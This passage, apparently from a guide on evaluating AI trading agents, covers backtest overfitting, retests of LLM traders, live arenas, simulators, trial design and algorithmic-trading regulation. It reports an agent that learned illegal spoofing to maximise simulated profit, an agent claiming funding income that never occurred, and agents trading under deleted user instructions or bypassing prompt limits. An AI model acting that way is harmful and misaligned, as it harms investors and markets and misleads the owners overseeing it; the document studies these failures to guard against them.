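Counting the versions is the hard part, because a hundred prompts that lead an agent to hold nearly the same stocks are not a hundred separate attempts. Their Sharpe ratios will differ little, which makes s small. With an s of 0.3, the threshold for 100 versions drops to 0.76 and the deflated Sharpe ratio rises to 82%. But only a developer who kept the results of every version, including the failures, can calculate s. The formula also does not account for trading costs, so the returns used in it should already be net of them.

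Xu and colleagues found neither this statistic nor any other correction for multiple attempts in the evaluations of 16 papers on AI agents.

### Strategies sold by banks

Investment banks sell rule-based trading strategies to pension funds and other large investors, usually citing a backtest that ends on the launch day. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) compares 215 of these strategies before and after launch. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% after launch, which LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, summarizes as a drop from 1.20 to 0.31.

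Performance fell from backtest to live trading by over 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting is the natural explanation, because more rules give the designer more ways to fit the past. Complex strategies may also trade more and cost more to run, which could explain some of the difference.

The Sharpe ratios of strategies that banks later withdrew fell even further, by 90%, according to *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, while investors typically allow for a fall of 50%.

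*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), a newer and larger study, covered 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. It measured all returns before transaction costs, both in the backtest and after launch, so costs cannot explain the fall it found. The study compared the six or twelve months before launch with the same length of time afterwards and scaled all strategies to a volatility of 10% a year. Returns fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points, more than regression to the mean would produce. At that volatility, the fall equals 0.21 to 0.31 in Sharpe ratio, much less than the drop of 0.89 in the older study, which compared whole backtests with whole live records.

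Liu attributes most of the fall from backtested to live returns to launch timing. Suppose a bank launches a carry strategy, which buys high-yielding assets and sells low-yielding ones, after its backtest shows a 10% return for the past year. If the average carry strategy returned 8% that year, this one beat it by only two points, and the other eight depend on whether carry keeps doing well. When Liu measured each strategy against the average of its own group, backtested returns barely predicted live ones. The fall was over four points larger for strategies launched when their group had been doing unusually well than for those launched when it had been doing badly. Launching many similar strategies at once didn't predict a larger average fall, so the evidence that crowding caused it is weak.

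Banks never launch the strategies whose backtests fail, so the sample contains only those that looked good enough to sell. (Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data, which has no financial interest in the strategies.)

An agent that only buys stocks can benefit from timing in the same way. If it returned 25% in a year when the average stock in its list returned 20%, most of its return came from the general rise in those stocks, so the backtest is weak evidence of the agent's skill.

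### After publication

The best-known estimate of what competition does to a strategy comes from academic research. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics of companies that 80 published studies had found to predict stock returns. For each one they built a paper portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest expected returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. They then followed it through three periods:

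| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own sample | 27 years | 0.58% |
| After the sample, before publication | 4.7 years | 0.40% |
| After publication | 13 years | 0.26% |

McLean and Pontiff estimate that a portfolio's average return is 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication than it was within the sample, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that existed only through luck or data mining should weaken as soon as the original sample ends, whereas traders who learn of it from the journal can act only after publication. The 26% is therefore an upper limit on the effect of data mining, because some traders will have read the work before it appeared in print. The further fall of 32 percentage points is a lower limit on the effect of publication.

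These returns exclude trading costs in every period, so costs can't directly explain the decline. But costs do affect which profits survive. Returns fell more after publication for portfolios of liquid stocks, which are cheap to trade, than for portfolios of illiquid ones. The remaining paper profits are concentrated in the stocks that are most expensive to trade, which fits with the tiny net returns that Chen and Velikov found.

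*Why and how systematic strategies decay* puts more weight on overfitting. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how far Sharpe ratios fell, and each later year adds five percentage points to the fall. That trend fits both explanations, since researchers have tried more patterns over time and more money has been invested in the published ones. But the other strong predictors, including the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, relate directly to overfitting. This agrees with what Suhonen and colleagues found for complex bank strategies.

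Both explanations lead to the same conclusion for an agent built on a language model, because a model that learned its trading ideas from books and papers learned them after publication. If it uses a textbook signal that earned 0.58% a month in the original study, 0.26% is a better starting estimate, still before costs.

### Retesting AI agents over two decades

Li and colleagues built a backtesting system called FINSABER to check earlier claims about LLM traders. They began with FinMem on the stocks and dates that its developers had used, October 2022 to April 2023, and ran it with two OpenAI models. The figures are total returns:

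| Stock | FinMem as published | Rerun, GPT-4o mini | Rerun, GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 43.1% |
| Amazon | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.2% |

All eight reruns earned less than the published figures. Commissions may explain some of the difference, since Li and colleagues charged a broker's commission and note that earlier papers left out their exact costs. But the two rerun models differ by 15 to 23 points on every stock, and the data cover only six months, so the shortfall can't be attributed to any one cause.

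FINSABER then extends the test to 2004–2024 and to more than 100 stocks, selected at regular intervals from the companies in the S&P 500 at that time, including those later delisted. With stocks drawn at random, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. FinAgent earned 4.5% with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1% a year with a ratio of −0.25. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain. Both tended to hold too little in rising markets and too much in falling ones.

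FinAgent's one good result was on stocks that had recently risen, where it returned 14.0% a year against 9.9% for buying and holding, though its Sharpe ratio was much lower (0.10 against 0.38).

The commission was the same in the longer, broader test, so the choice of stocks and dates more likely explains the lost advantage. Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft are now known to have performed well. The models' training data may also have covered much of the test period. That should have helped them, which makes their failure to beat a passive portfolio stronger evidence against them.

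Models can remember a substantial amount about past stock moves. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The correlation between its ranking and the true one was 0.69. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero.

### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang's rta-bench-1, with its news replayed by publication time and its charge for each fill, deals with several of these problems at once. Half of its planned runs also hide company names. The table shows the range of the six models' average returns in those runs, beside a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and a simple trend-following rule:

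| Period | Six models | S&P 500 fund | Trend following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, January to November | −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| 2022, falling market | −8.4% to 1.4% | −18.6% | −5.9% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | 0.9% to 25.4% | 17.2% | 67.4% |

The models' apparent skill in 2022 may come from holding, on average, only 44% of their money in stocks that year. Wang separated this kind of exposure from stock picking by comparing each run with four factors: the market, company size, growth and momentum. These factors accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and none of the 91 runs had a significant alpha.

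That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run with about a year of returns needs an alpha of roughly 14% a year to be statistically significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It is −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so agents of this design are unlikely to have more than a very small positive alpha on average.

Wang charged trading costs, so missing costs can't be the explanation, but the costs aren't the whole explanation either. Measured from the opening price and before costs, the stocks the agents bought beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.18% over the next five days, which chance could easily produce. The stocks they sold beat it by 0.32%. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision 1,000 times with a random one from the same sector. The real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th for an agent without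 skill.

The agents hurt returns most in 2020. They held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19, 14% at the low on March 23, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A stress test with fixed holdings would have missed this loss, because it came from selling and then waiting to buy back.

In 2026 the best and worst models finished 8.7 points apart on average, compared with 5.2 points for repeated runs of one model. A ranking based on a single run of each model would therefore depend largely on luck.

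### Live arenas

A live arena gives several models current prices and news and lets them trade as events happen, so neither the news nor a model's memory can leak the outcome. The fills may still be simulated.

LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena, three of the best-known arenas, run paper accounts, which trade at live prices with simulated money and fills. They send no orders to an exchange, so their trades don't move the price, and their designers choose any trading costs included in the scores, as in a backtest. Their results can show whether a model's decisions hold up on unseen data, but not whether its trades would have cost more than assumed.

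Alpha Arena, run by the company nof1, placed real orders. Each of six models received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, so the results include exchange fees, the spread and funding payments. Little can be learned about market impact from accounts that small. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* also points out that such tournaments publish profits and losses without a record of how each agent reached its trades.

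Luck has a large effect on the results of short contests, whether or not they use real money. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days. Over 50 trading days, the annualized Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the highest ratio among ten unrelated worthless strategies would average about 3.5. A backtest can be repeated with other seeds or on other years, but a live contest covers each day only once, and a model released next year can't be entered in this year's contest.

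### A fleet with real money

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes two systems developed by DX Research Group (DXRG), the source of the largest record of AI agents trading their users' own money. The paper shows what happened to agents in production, but neither system has a matching backtest, so it can't show how far live results fell below backtested ones.

The first system ran from February 26 to March 18, 2026. Users put ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 vaults. An agent running on the model Qwen3-235B traded each vault in a market of 12 memecoins, tokens with little purpose beyond speculation. The median vault ended with 49% of its deposit, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit.

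Yet users withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited. This is consistent with the median if the large vaults lost little, or if some owners withdrew ether that their agents had hardly traded, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. A developer should ask for both, because the median counts every user equally and the 92% gives more weight to users who deposited more.

Costs probably explain a good part of these losses. Each swap of one token for another cost 2.3%, 23 times the 10 basis points assumed in many backtests. An account that moved all its money in and out of tokens would lose half of it to fees after about 15 round trips, even if prices didn't change. The fleet made about 300,000 on-chain actions, or 86 per vault. If every action had been a swap of a tenth of the account, fees would have taken about 20% of the capital. If every action had been a swap of a fifth of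 the account, they would have taken about 40%.

The agents also crowded into the same trades. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within one hour. The paper reports 3,878 episodes in which at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. Two vaults typically had 30% of their tokens in common at the start and 47% by the end. All the agents ran on the same model with similar prompts, so this is close to the worst case for overlap.

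### A fleet that lost money on paper

DXRG's second system, which uses mostly paper accounts, has been running since June 2026. Its agents trade about 100 perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's live prices. The simulator understates trading costs by filling orders without slippage and charging no funding. It also liquidates losing positions later than the real exchange would, because it assumes a maintenance margin of only 0.4%. At five-times leverage, it closes a long position after the price falls 19.7%, compared with 11.1% if the exchange required a 10% margin, as it may for a small coin.

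Even so, the fleet lost $217,000 between June 8 and July 26, with fees restated at 5.5 basis points per trade. With every trading cost set to zero, it would still have lost $148,000, which is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that costs aren't the only problem. Real slippage and earlier liquidations would have made the loss larger.

The agents also did worse than a sample of people making small trades on Hyperliquid. Over four days in August, the agents closed 41% of their trades at a profit, compared with 50% for the human traders. Over a week, 15% of the agents made money, compared with 53% of the human traders. The sample comes from the exchange's leaderboard and may favor successful traders, so the true gap could be smaller.

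One cause was leverage that took no account of risk. The paper sorts 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the coin's price had been moving:

| | Calmest sixth | Third sixth | Wildest sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly move | 0.31% | 0.70% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| Share liquidated | 0.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.45% | −0.98% |

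In the least volatile group of coins, a typical hourly move of 0.31% corresponds to about 1.5% a day, so the 19.7% fall that triggers liquidation is about 13 times a typical day's move. In the most volatile group, it is little more than twice. The agents used the same leverage in both groups and put slightly more money into the riskier coins. The users' risk setting largely determined the leverage. Prompting the model to state how far the price could fall before liquidation didn't help. Agents that stated it were liquidated in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't.

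The 205 liquidations were 3.2% of the positions but caused 74% of the gross losses. Agents using momentum strategies at the highest trading-frequency setting had 128 of the liquidations. They held about 11% of the positions, so nearly one in five of their positions ended in liquidation. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings did. An average over the whole fleet would hide the high liquidation rate of this configuration, which users should never have been offered.

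Better exit rules would have reduced the fleet's losses but not made it profitable. DXRG calculated that automatically closing every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the result by 39 basis points per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. The best of 16 exit rules still lost 9.5 basis points per position, though the interval around that estimate includes a small profit.

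Small differences in timing add noise to all these figures. When DXRG ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other made $21. The results for two more pairs were +$17 and −$38, and +$9 and −$75.

### Results that favor the strategies

Live trading costs can be lower than researchers assume, as Frazzini and colleagues found for one large manager. Backtests using the earlier, higher estimates would have led researchers to reject strategies that were profitable at scale.

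Bank strategies also look better in combination than one at a time. In a later study, Suhonen and Lennkh followed the live results of 349 strategies from 17 banks between 2008 and 2017. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, reports an average return of 0.80% a year above the risk-free rate and a Sharpe ratio of 0.88, before costs. These figures imply a volatility of only about 0.9% a year, far below that of a single strategy, so they evidently describe all the strategies held together. Holding hundreds of strategies cancels much of the random variation in each. The stock strategies on their own had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.21.

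In July 2026, JPMorgan reported a simulation in which all eight AI agents it tested beat both a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds and the bank's own rule-based model for recognizing market conditions (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations*, 2026, relaying a Bloomberg report).

Trading costs are unlikely to overturn such a result if the agents move money between a few large funds. An agent that switched its entire portfolio every month would trade 24 times its capital a year, and at 2 basis points per dollar traded it would pay about 0.5% of its capital. Selection and the models' memory of past markets are greater worries. All eight agents were also tested on the same history, so their eight wins are much weaker evidence than eight independent wins would be.

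The bank's strategists warned that the simulations don't prove AI can consistently beat the market. They said they were enthusiastic about the technology but "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent".

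## Deciding whether an AI trading agent is ready for real money

A developer can find many of an agent's faults before risking much money on it. A daily backtest that includes trading costs takes minutes to run on stored decisions. The developer can then test the agent on a replay of recorded order books, in a simulated market that reacts to its orders, in a paper account and finally in a small live account. Each test takes more time or money than the one before it, so an agent that fails one doesn't need the rest.

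The daily backtest is mainly useful for rejecting agents. If the profit disappears when fills move to the next close, or when costs rise to 20 basis points, a more realistic test is unlikely to restore it. Passing is much weaker evidence that an agent is ready, because the backtest uses prices that the agent's trades never affected and that its language model may have memorized.

### Replaying recorded order books

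An exchange's full record lists every order that traders placed, changed or cancelled, and when they did so. A program can use it to rebuild the order book at any moment and fill the agent's orders against the shares available at that time. The test therefore includes the actual spread, partial fills and price moves that happen while the model is computing.

In a replay of recorded order-book data, the other traders can't react to the agent. Suppose a stock's midpoint is $100.00 and sellers offer 500 shares at every cent from $100.01 upward. An agent that buys 5,000 shares in one order pays $100.055 on average, a cost of 5.5 basis points. If it instead sends ten orders of 500 shares a minute apart, it meets the recorded book each time and always pays $100.01, so the cost drops to 1 basis point. For a $500,000 purchase in a stock with 2% daily volatility and $200 million of daily volume, the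 square-root law gives an average impact of 6.7 basis points. A developer who tunes an agent on such a replay will end up with one that splits its orders ever more finely, because its earlier orders never raise the price of later ones.

Simulating limit orders requires an assumption about the agent's place in the queue. Suppose an agent offers to buy at $99.99 and 2,000 shares are ahead of it at that price. If sellers trade 1,500 shares there and the price then rises to $100.20, the agent gets nothing. If they trade 5,000 shares and the price falls to $99.80, it gets the shares at a loss. A simulator that fills every order as soon as a trade happens at its price would fill the agent in both cases, and so record a gain the agent would have missed.

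Finishing a replay is also weak evidence that a program does what its designer wanted. In *AlphaOpsBench*, a language model turned written ideas for trading on Polymarket into code, and 99% of 783,655 scheduled replays finished. In a separate test, only 55 of 360 attempts at controlled tasks passed every check on whether the program carried out the idea. None of the 240 attempts at real strategies was confirmed to pass.

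Replay is most useful for agents that trade within the day or in thin markets. It adds little for a $100,000 account that buys large stocks in the opening auction.

### Simulated markets that react

In a reactive simulator, the agent's orders can change what happens next. ABIDES, which David Byrd and colleagues published in 2020, fills a simulated exchange with programmed traders. One of its standard markets has 1,116 traders, some of which trade at random while others estimate the stock's value, follow trends or act as market makers. An order moves the price only through what these traders do, not through a formula. MarS, a newer simulator, uses a generative model to produce the market's next orders. Xu and colleagues point out that its response to trading still needs checking against real executions of a relevant size.

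Different simulators can give very different answers about large orders. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, built a simple simulator in which the price responds to the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. They fitted the response to data on five Nasdaq stocks and then ran a similar test in ABIDES. A probe placed orders near the best price, and the researchers compared the midpoint one second later with the midpoint in the same simulated market without the probe. The table shows the move in the direction of the probe's orders, as a share of half the spread:

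| Size of the probe's orders, relative to normal depth | ABIDES | Response fitted to Microsoft's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 times | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 6 times | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The simulators give similar results for small orders but different results for large ones, where a developer most needs a simulator. Neither result settles what would happen in a real market, because the Nasdaq data cover one day in June 2012 and the ABIDES traders follow hand-written rules. The TradeGauntlet market also has only one stock, with constant depth at three price levels on each side, and no delays, auctions or competing strategies.

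Before relying on a simulator, a developer can send it parent orders for 0.1%, 1% and 10% of daily volume and check that impact roughly triples at each step, as the square-root law predicts. If it doesn't, the developer should take the impact charge from the square-root formula and use the simulator for other questions.

A simulator is better at showing how an agent behaves. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for $18.60. When told to buy 40 lots cheaply, Haiku completed about 60% of the order and Sonnet nearly all of it. When told to quote prices to both buyers and sellers, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions because a new order matched one it had left in the book. Surveillance systems look for such trades because they can create false volume. Haiku gave at least one unreadable reply in 98 of its 1,440 sessions, and Sonnet did so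 in 20 of its 240. The simulator treated an unreadable reply as a decision to do nothing, and the developer of a live system also has to choose how to handle one.

### What an agent learns when trading is free

Training an agent in a simulator, or choosing among prompts by their backtested returns, favors whatever behavior earns the most in the simulation. If the simulation leaves out trading costs, that behavior includes trading too much.

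Suppose an agent's forecasts of stock returns are right on average and scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 10 basis points. If trading were free, the agent would do best by buying every stock with a positive forecast, earning an average of 8 basis points per trade. But a round trip costs 10 basis points, 5 each way, so in live trading it loses an average of 2 per trade. An agent trained with that cost included would buy only when the forecast exceeded 10 basis points, which happens for 16% of the stocks. Those trades earn 15.3 basis points on average, or 5.3 after costs. Subtracting costs after training can't produce this result, because the agent has already learned to make the unprofitable trades.

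Impossible fills cause a similar problem. On Polymarket, one YES share and one NO share in the same event together pay $1. If YES costs 48 cents and NO costs 50, buying both looks like a certain profit of 2 cents. An agent trained in a simulation where both orders always fill will search for such pairs. In a live market, one order may fill without the other, which leaves the agent with an ordinary bet.

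David Byrd documented a more serious case in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). Byrd trained a simple agent to maximize its profit in a simulated stock market, and it learned to spoof without being told about spoofing. Spoofing, which is illegal, means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders move the price. The profit in the simulation depended on how the simulated traders reacted. Byrd then used a program that recognizes spoofing to adjust the agent's reward. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing.

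The case shows why a developer should read an agent's orders as well as its returns. A very profitable agent may have found a weakness in the simulator or an illegal strategy.

### A paper account

Besides showing how the agent decides on new data, a paper account tests whether the whole system works on schedule. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes many failures that no backtest would show:

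- In one 48-hour window, 24 of 35 new positions lacked the protective order that should have come with them, because the system had reached a quota.
- In one set of tests, 14.9% of the agents' calls to their tools failed although the connection reported success.
- One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy instructions that its user had deleted, and still cited them three weeks later.
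- Some agents reported income from funding payments in a simulator that made none.

The last example is a reason to calculate profits from recorded fills and never from what the agent writes.

If an agent places 300 orders in a row without an unhandled error, its true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because an agent with a 1% error rate would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of such a run. The hypothetical agent, which places four orders a day, would need 75 trading days to place 300 orders.

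A developer should also run several identical copies of the agent, because one paper account shows only one of many possible outcomes. DXRG gave language models the same market situation three times and required a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed the coin or the direction in 35% of the cases, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. The choices were no better than chance in any of the repeats, so the variation did no measurable harm. When DXRG ran agents with identical prompt templates, their results ended about $3,500 apart, and it now treats any smaller difference between two versions as noise.

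The fills are still simulated, so only real orders can test the developer's cost formula.

### Measuring the gap between paper and reality

André Perold's *The Implementation Shortfall* (1988) gave the standard measure of trading costs. It compares the real account with a paper account that trades the full quantity, at no cost, at the price when the trader decided to trade. The difference in profit, called the implementation shortfall, includes slippage, fees and the profit missed on orders that weren't filled.

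Suppose an agent decides to buy 500 shares when the midpoint is $100.00. By the time its order reaches the market, the midpoint is $100.10. The agent buys 400 shares at $100.14 on average and pays a commission of $1. The other 100 shares don't fill, and the stock closes at $101.00.

| Part of the shortfall | Calculation | Amount | Share of the $50,000 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 400 × $0.10 | $40 | 8.0 bp |
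| Spread and impact | 400 × $0.04 | $16 | 3.2 bp |
| Commission | | $1 | 0.2 bp |
| Shares not bought | 100 × $1.00 | $100 | 20.0 bp |
| Total | | $157 | 31.4 bp |

The paper account gains $500 and the real one $343. A report that covered only the filled shares would show a cost of 11.4 basis points of the order and omit the largest cost, the gain missed on the unfilled shares. If the stock had fallen, not buying those shares would have saved money. On average, though, missed trades hurt a skilled agent because the stocks it wants to buy tend to rise.

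Valuing unfilled shares at the closing price understates their cost, because anyone who still wanted them would also have to pay the spread and market impact. In one of Nandi and colleagues' tests, a simple program completed about 20 percentage points less of a parent order under a strict limit on resting orders, but the measured shortfall didn't detectably change. The results should therefore include the percentage filled alongside the shortfall.

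To calculate trading costs, the system has to record the midpoint price when the agent decides to trade, the midpoint when the order is sent, every fill, and the closing price. Many trading systems store only the fills, which makes it impossible to separate the cost of delay from the other costs later.

### Why a live trial settles costs before skill

The number of orders needed to detect a cost at two standard errors is:

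orders = (2 × noise per order ÷ cost)²

A stock with 2% daily volatility moves about 50 basis points in 24 minutes of trading. If that is the noise in each measurement, detecting a cost of 5 basis points takes (2 × 50 ÷ 5)² = 400 orders, or 100 trading days for the hypothetical agent.

For skill, the equivalent formula is:

years = (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)²

Confirming that a strategy is profitable takes four years if its true Sharpe ratio is 1, ten times as long as measuring its trading costs, and 16 years if the ratio is 0.5. Costs are faster to measure because an order's cost shows up within minutes, before the stock has moved far, while the profit arrives over days in which the whole market moves too.

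Even these numbers are too low to be reliable, because an estimate will exceed two standard errors only about half the time if the true value is exactly two standard errors. For an 80% chance, the developer needs 784 orders to detect the cost and almost eight years to detect the skill.

The price used for comparison makes a large difference to how fast costs can be measured:

| Starting price | Noise per order | Orders to detect 5 bp | Trading days |
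|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint when the order leaves | 5 bp (assumed) | 4 | 1 |
| Midpoint 24 minutes earlier, at the decision | 50 bp | 400 | 100 |
| Previous close, for a fill at the next open | 100 bp | 1,600 | 400 |

Comparing fill prices with the midpoint when the order is sent provides a cost estimate almost immediately, but it covers only the spread and market impact. Measuring the cost of delay requires comparing fills with one of the earlier prices. Buying and selling equal amounts each day helps because a rising market makes buying look more costly and selling less costly, and these errors tend to offset each other.

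After 100 days with $100,000, the hypothetical agent should have made about $8,900 after costs of 5 basis points per trade, with a standard deviation of about $9,400. An agent with a true expected return of 22.5% a year would therefore lose money in about one trial in six, and an agent with no skill would make money almost half the time. The trial's profit is close to worthless as evidence, although most people will look at it first.

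Counting trades instead of days can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The agent earns about 100 basis points per position before costs, while a stock typically moves 6.3% in ten days. If the positions were independent, the profit would be two standard errors above zero after 160 positions, or 80 days. But the agent holds twenty stocks that rise and fall together, and at its Sharpe ratio of 1.67, reaching two standard errors would take about 360 days. DXRG found that intervals based on single positions were about 2.5 times too narrow, and it now counts each market day as one observation.

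### Designing the trial

A live trial should run alongside a backtest of the same days that uses the agent's recorded decisions. Market moves then affect both accounts almost equally, so the difference between them is the shortfall that the backtest's cost formula should have predicted.

The developer should fix the number of orders before the trial starts, because stopping on the first good day can make almost any agent look proven. DXRG saw one p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong, rise from 0.007 to 0.19 and then fall to 0.028 as data arrived.

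A trial this small says almost nothing about market impact. With 50 basis points of noise, the number of orders needed to detect the impact predicted by the square-root law is inversely proportional to capital:

| Capital | Predicted impact | Orders to detect it | Trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.7 bp | 22,500 | 5,625 |
| $1 million | 2.1 bp | 2,250 | 563 |
| $10 million | 6.7 bp | 225 | 56 |
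| $100 million | 21.1 bp | 23 | 6 |

An owner who plans to run $10 million should raise the capital in steps and measure market impact again at each step. Tripling the capital raises the predicted impact by a factor of 1.7, so the owner can discover that the formula is wrong before losing much money.

A limit on total losses protects the money but doesn't test the agent's skill. If the trial ends when the $100,000 account is down $10,000, an agent with no skill reaches that limit within 100 days about a third of the time, while an agent with a true return of 22.5% a year reaches it about 8% of the time. The limit should reflect what the owner can afford to lose, and reaching it should lead to a review.

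### Limits that the model can't override

An agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt, but a limit in the code between the model and the exchange applies regardless of the model's output.

Nandi and colleagues compared a reminder about conduct with code that rejected orders. The one-sentence reminder cut the sessions in which Sonnet traded with itself from 10 of 30 to 2 of 30, and code that rejected such orders cut them to zero. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the reminder only reduced its completed trading by about a fifth. DXRG's two fleets gave users the same slider for how often an agent should trade. In the first, the system enforced the slider setting even when the user's written strategy called for more trades. In the second, written strategies routinely overrode it.

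In the TradeGauntlet sessions, the limits in the code reduced Sonnet's completed trades by about 15%, mostly because of a rule on how many price levels it could quote at once. Limits can also hide a problem with the model. If the code blocks self-trading, the count of self-trades will be zero even if the model attempts them. A developer should run the agent in the simulator with the limits off, to see what it tries to do, and then with them on, to see whether they work.

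A limit on each order isn't enough, because an agent can place six orders of $5,000 where the limit blocks one of $30,000. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, expects firms to check both the parent order and the running total of the smaller orders, and to have hard blocks that a trader can't override alone. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary of the briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that firms should allow for signals that vary from run to run when they set their limits.

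Reasonable limits for the hypothetical agent's $100,000 trial would be $7,500 per order, $40,000 of trading a day, a fixed list of large stocks, no borrowing, and no order priced more than 1% from the last trade. The agent normally places $5,000 orders and trades $20,000 a day, so it would reach the limits only when something has gone wrong. The owner also needs a switch that cancels all open orders at once and works without the model.

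### A changed agent is a new agent

ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk or compliance. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed and trading new instruments. It also warns that many small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested.

By that standard, a new model version or a rewritten prompt is a material change, and even the layout of the information matters. The agents in DXRG's second fleet saw a list of nine coins, the top three each by gains, losses and volume. Those coins made up 46.5% of the agents' purchases and short sales, compared with 8.9% if the agents had picked at random. The third-ranked gainer attracted 1.75 times as many trades as the fourth, which wasn't on the list.

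When an agent changes, the measured cost of a $5,000 order still applies if the new agent trades in the same way, because that cost depends mainly on the stock, the broker and the time of day. Evidence of skill has to be gathered again from the start. Xu and colleagues add that every new model version needs its own check for what it has memorized about each test period. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, a live record would take four years to become statistically convincing, and providers often retire a model sooner. Most owners of language-model agents will therefore never have a convincing live record for the exact agent they are running. They can only limit what it may lose and keep checking that its costs stay below its plausible profit.

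A developer should at least keep the model version fixed where the provider allows it, and log every change to the agent with its date. Without that log, nobody can tell which version of the agent produced which results.

### Rules in force in 2026

The main European Union text is Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6), which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must have a testing method, and a person designated by senior management must authorize the step. The firm must test in an environment separate from live trading. Article 8 covers the equivalent of a capped live trial, requiring the firm to set limits in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of trading venues. Other articles require a switch that cancels every open order and an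 annual stress test at twice the highest trading volume of the past six months.

ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 builds on this regulation. It treats a trade as algorithmic if a program chooses any parameter of the order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a human approves it. A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. According to the briefing, the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually.

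The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority publishes the British text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which shows that the latest change to these testing rules was to the annual self-assessment, in October 2025.

The US SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price or size looks like an error. The broker must control these checks itself. Nandi and colleagues (November 2026) treat the rule as the closest match to their own limits, but it doesn't require the caps they set on total resting orders.

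The SEC first enforced its market access rule against Knight Capital. In August 2012, a faulty software update caused Knight to send more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes it traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. No backtest of Knight's strategies would have found the fault, but a limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders.

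FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its December 2025 oversight report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It published further observations on January 27, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). In those observations, titled *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among the types that firms are beginning to explore. The risks he names include agents that exceed their authority and poorly designed reward functions that harm investors. The observations create no new requirements, and FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as to any other technology.

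**Showing backtests to customers.** The SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers, adopted in December 2020, counts a backtest as hypothetical performance. An adviser who advertises one needs policies to ensure that it suits the intended audience, and must explain its assumptions, risks and limitations. In the first case under the rule, in August 2023, the SEC charged the adviser Titan, which had advertised annualized returns of up to 2,700% for a crypto strategy. The figure assumed that the strategy's first three weeks would repeat for a year, a calculation that turns a three-week gain of about 21% into 2,700%.

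CFTC Rule 4.41 requires commodity trading advisors and fund operators to attach a prescribed warning to simulated results. The warning states that the trades were never executed, that the results may not properly reflect factors such as a lack of liquidity, and that simulated programs benefit from hindsight.

These rules mostly apply to firms. An individual who runs an agent in a personal account is subject to the broker's limits and any they set themselves.

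### The gates

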